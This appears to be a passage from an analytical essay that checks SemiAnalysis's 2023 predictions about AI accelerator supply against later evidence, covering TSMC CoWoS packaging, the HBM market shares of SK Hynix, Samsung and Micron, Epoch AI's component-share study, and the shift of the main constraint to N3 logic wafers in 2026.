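CoWoS stayed scarce even as H100s became easier to buy, because other products took up much of the new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that AMD shipped about 115,000 MI300X GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2024, up from 34,000 in the first. At 16 packages per wafer, the fourth-quarter total needed about 7,200 wafers, enough to package 200,000 H100s. Google and Amazon were also expanding production of their own accelerators, and Nvidia was starting to make Blackwell. SemiAnalysis's 26 July report attributed a GPU shortage lasting through mid-2024 to the lack of CoWoS. That was about right for the H100, but using it to predict when TSMC would have spare packaging capacity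 would have given a date roughly nine months too early.

### CoWoS-L arrived with Blackwell

SemiAnalysis also expected CoWoS-L to ramp up in late 2023, but large volumes came about a year later, with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which use it. Nvidia's first quarter of substantial Blackwell sales ended in January 2025 and brought in $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 201,000 B200s, the main early Blackwell GPU, in the last three months of 2024. If shipment came eight weeks after packaging, TSMC was probably packaging B200s in bulk by that autumn.

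TSMC may have made smaller quantities earlier, and "ramp" does not specify a volume, but CoWoS-L had little effect on GPU supply in 2023. Its yields were initially lower than those of CoWoS-S, but by late 2024 a change to a mask (the template for a layer of the circuit pattern) had fixed the early problem. Production then grew quickly, and in the quarter after those first large sales, Blackwell accounted for nearly 70% of Nvidia's data center computing revenue.

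## Memory suppliers, and the shift of the shortage to logic chips by 2026

In SemiAnalysis's July 2023 report, Patel and colleagues expected SK Hynix to stay ahead of the other two HBM makers, with Samsung trying hard to catch up and Micron missing its target date. SK Hynix did keep its lead, but Micron started on time, and by mid-2025 it was earning more from HBM than Samsung was.

### How the memory makers did

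SK Hynix made nearly all HBM3 in mid-2023. In March 2024 it announced volume production of the next generation, HBM3E, with deliveries starting that month. It still took 64% of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

Samsung had expected to ship HBM3 in the second half of 2023, and that October it told investors it had started. But Reuters reported in July 2024 that Nvidia had only then cleared Samsung's HBM3 for the first time, and only for the H20, a weaker GPU for China. Samsung's HBM3 therefore probably contributed little to the growth in H100 supply. Its HBM3E was also late. An anonymous market commentary, alphasteve's *Has HBM replaced CoWoS as the binding constraint on AI accelerator output?* (2026), dates Nvidia's approval of the 12-layer version to September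 2025, a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing its own.

Micron announced in February 2024 that it had started volume production of HBM3E for Nvidia's H200. Patel and colleagues had found an early-2024 start hard to believe, citing Micron's trouble with HBM2E. But Micron skipped HBM3 and went straight to HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *New AI Accelerator Chips Boost HBM3 and HBM3e to Dominate 2024 Market*. It is less clear whether Micron was first, since it made its announcement about three weeks before SK Hynix, but SK Hynix also called its product the industry's first.

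The prediction that HBM3E would start shipping in "Q3/Q4" was too late if it meant the first shipments of any kind in 2024. But it was about Nvidia's next-generation GPU, and TSMC was probably packaging Blackwell in bulk by autumn 2024, so the prediction was about right in that sense.

Patel and colleagues also called Micron's target of a larger share in HBM than in ordinary DRAM "very bold", and here their doubts have held up better. Micron's HBM revenue did grow quickly, from just over $1 billion in the quarter to February 2025 to nearly $2 billion in the quarter to August, according to Epoch AI. But Counterpoint's figures show its share falling in 2026:

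| Share of HBM revenue | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% (the remainder) |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

For Micron's share of all DRAM, 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, gives TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Micron's DRAM revenue was $39.75 billion, up 10.4% from the second quarter, in a market of $192.6 billion, up 24.5%. Its share in the second quarter was therefore

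(39.75 ÷ 1.104) ÷ (192.6 ÷ 1.245) ≈ 23%

That is five percentage points more than its share of HBM. Micron may have come closer to its target in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was falling short.

Samsung recovered with HBM4. It started commercial shipments in February 2026, while SK Hynix reportedly began mass-production shipments to Nvidia only at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). Samsung used a newer DRAM process than its rivals and made the base die in its own chip factory. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had noted the base die plan as a possible advantage.

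Micron was behind both Korean companies on HBM4 in March 2026, according to a later SemiAnalysis report, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports that Nvidia has approved three HBM4 suppliers for Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, so Micron is presumably one of them.

SK Hynix was still the largest HBM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, but its technical lead was no longer clear. Counterpoint expects that Samsung could overtake it in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

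### Epoch AI's study of 2025

SemiAnalysis's larger claim was that packaging and memory were scarce while logic was plentiful. Epoch AI looked at whether this was still true in 2025 by estimating how much of each component went to the four largest American chip designers. For each component, the calculation is

share = (chips produced × amount needed per chip ÷ yield) ÷ total supply

Epoch AI based its chip counts on its sales estimates and added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's growing inventories, since unsold chips also use memory and packaging. It had no comparable inventory data for Google and Amazon, so it probably slightly underestimates how much memory and packaging they used.

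Total supply is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used a different method for each component. It based its CoWoS figure on its year-end capacity benchmarks and its HBM figure on Micron's estimates of the market's size in dollars. It estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from N5 and N3 wafers by an assumed price per wafer, then scaling up the result to include other manufacturers.

Epoch AI also allowed for the time between production and sale, so it compared chips sold in 2025 with logic wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. For packaging and memory, the period started in about November 2024.

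Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range with a most likely value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, and reported the median result. It later published quarterly data with revised methods, which give slightly lower shares for 2025:

| Component | Total supply in the first study | Share used by the four designers | Share in the later data |
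|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 87% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% | about 90% |
| N5 and N3 logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 10% |

The logic figures differ mostly because the supply estimates differ. The later data compare AI demand with a supply of about 3.8 million wafers for all of 2025. Ten percent of that is 380,000 wafers, close to the roughly 400,000 in the first study.

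If Epoch AI had overestimated the number of chips by, say, a fifth, all three shares would be too high by the same proportion, so there would still be a gap between logic and the other two components.

### Does a high share prove a bottleneck?

Epoch AI inferred from these shares that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. It was probably right, but the shares alone don't show it, because hardly anyone except AI chip designers needs HBM. If the memory makers had produced twice as much and cut the price, AI chips would still have used nearly all of it.

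This is a bigger problem for HBM than for CoWoS, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply by sales, which leave out idle production lines. It measures CoWoS supply by capacity, so idle lines would lower the AI share. If the capacity estimate was right, TSMC's lines must have been nearly full in late 2024, when the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity.

A low share can also be misleading. TSMC's logic lines could be full even if AI used only 12% of their output, with phone and PC chips taking the rest. AI designers would then have to outbid other customers to get more capacity, though this might not be difficult with so many of them.

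The four designers bought only about 64% of the world's HBM in the fourth quarter of 2024, but the rest was not necessarily spare, because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December. If most were 16 GB stacks at $12–15 per gigabyte, they cost $1.3–1.7 billion, or about half the value of the HBM that the four designers did not buy that quarter.

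Better evidence would show that more of a component would have led to more finished chips. Stockpiles are useful because parts pile up when something else is missing. In 2023 Nvidia had logic dies waiting for packaging, which is good evidence that packaging was scarcer than the dies. Unfilled orders, delivery times, prices and factory utilization also help. For 2025, Epoch AI cites TSMC's statements that CoWoS was sold out, and says that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year.

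Epoch AI's quarterly data suggest that packaging was the tighter limit in 2024 and memory by late 2025. The four designers used 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, then 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Their share of CoWoS fell from 98% in late 2024 to 84% a year later. The 2024 figures fit SemiAnalysis's ranking of packaging above memory, though the data do not cover 2023. The 97% figure is uncertain because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter.

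This is partly because newer GPUs carry much more memory. The B300, a later Blackwell GPU, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in the H100. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled in 2025, to about $24 billion, while the market roughly doubled. HBM made up 60% of what the four designers spent on components that year, far more than logic or packaging.

### CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 2026

TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity again in 2025, ending the year at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's benchmarks for the end of 2026 are 90,000–110,000, but more recent reports are higher. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives about 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites industry talk of at least 200,000 in 2027.

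TSMC's plans fit the higher figures. Focus Taiwan reported that B.Z. Tien, a TSMC vice president, said capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, which stacks chips directly on top of each other, would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. If CoWoS capacity alone grew 80% a year from 70,000 wafers a month, it would reach 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 a year later.

### Why logic became scarce

SemiAnalysis's account of the shortage had changed since 2023. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called TSMC's N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and memory the next biggest. They described CoWoS as "tight but easing". Computing power was so scarce that rental prices were still rising even for Hopper GPUs.

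Until then, phones and PCs had used most N3 wafers, while Nvidia made Hopper and Blackwell on the older N5 family. In 2026 the main AI chip designers moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia was switching to it for Rubin, Google for its newer TPUs and Amazon for Trainium3. AMD was already using it. The processors and networking chips in AI servers also needed N3 wafers.

TSMC was not ready for so much new demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. More money could not fix this quickly, because chipmaking machines have to stand in a clean room, a very large space with almost no dust, and TSMC had run out of clean-room space. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for the next two years.

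They estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also expected TSMC to run N3 above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, by getting extra wafers from its machines and moving some production steps to other factories.

These figures also show that the share of a component AI uses is a poor measure of its scarcity. AI was expected to use a smaller share of N3 in 2026 than it had used of CoWoS in late 2025, yet Chiam and colleagues considered N3 the tighter limit. Epoch AI's figure of 10–12% for 2025 was a poor guide to the coming shortage because it combined N3 with N5, and most AI chips had not yet moved to N3.

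N3 had none of the slack that N5 had in 2023, but falling phone sales could still free some wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if TSMC moved part of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026:

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra Google TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 700,000 | about 1.5 million |

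The larger scenario implies about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, compared with 30–51 working H100 dies. A Rubin GPU contains more than one large die, and the estimate may also allow for other N3 chips in the same servers. Each new GPU takes up much more of TSMC's logic capacity than an H100 did. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging, so the table gives an upper limit.

### Memory in 2026

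Memory makers were also short of clean-room space, and HBM uses a lot of it. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. Unless the makers add capacity, each increase in HBM output therefore causes a larger cut in ordinary DRAM output.

Ordinary memory became so expensive that its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM, so memory makers had less reason to switch production to HBM. Chiam and colleagues thought AI customers would have to pay more than their existing contract prices for additional supply.

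Weak sales of phones and PCs would ease the memory shortage somewhat. A 25% fall in shipments would free memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand, or nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand measured in bits. The freed capacity would produce less HBM than that, because HBM needs much more wafer capacity per bit. Chiam and colleagues also expected shipments to fall by only 10–15%.

Prices later in the year support their view that memory was very scarce. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times its level a year earlier, though the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028. In August, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more eight-layer HBM4, partly because supply was tight (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward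 8-high as memory supply stays tight*).

Analysts did not all rank the constraints in the same order. In May, alphasteve argued that HBM was tighter than either logic or packaging.

### Was packaging still short?

Chiam and colleagues had two reasons for thinking CoWoS was becoming less of a problem. TSMC was planning CoWoS capacity around N3 supply, since there was little point in building packaging lines for logic dies it could not make. Customers also had alternatives. Nvidia had used Amkor to package H200s for China, and Google and Amazon were starting to use EMIB, Intel's competing method.

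Other reports describe a more serious shortage. In April 2026, Chen wrote in *CoWoS capacity emerges as AI bottleneck* that advanced packaging was in "severe shortage" and that Nvidia had reserved most of TSMC's best capacity. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei called CoWoS "extremely tight" in July.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Packaging can be in very short supply even as the shortage shrinks, and Cortex Advisory cites a June report from TrendForce that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. The main constraint can also differ between companies. With most of the CoWoS capacity reserved, Nvidia might be waiting for logic dies or memory while a smaller customer with enough of both cannot get them packaged.

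Still, evidence from later in 2026 suggests that packaging eased less than the March report implied. In September, N3, CoWoS and TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported an eight-month wait for packaging equipment, up from three to six months in 2023. TSMC would be less likely to consider a 20% price increase if it had spare capacity.

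Logic will probably take longer to expand. In July, TSMC said it planned three more N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It was also converting N5 equipment to N3, a sign that N3 was the scarcer of the two. In October it added another N3 factory in Tainan, which will not start volume production until the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). Wei said that month that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).
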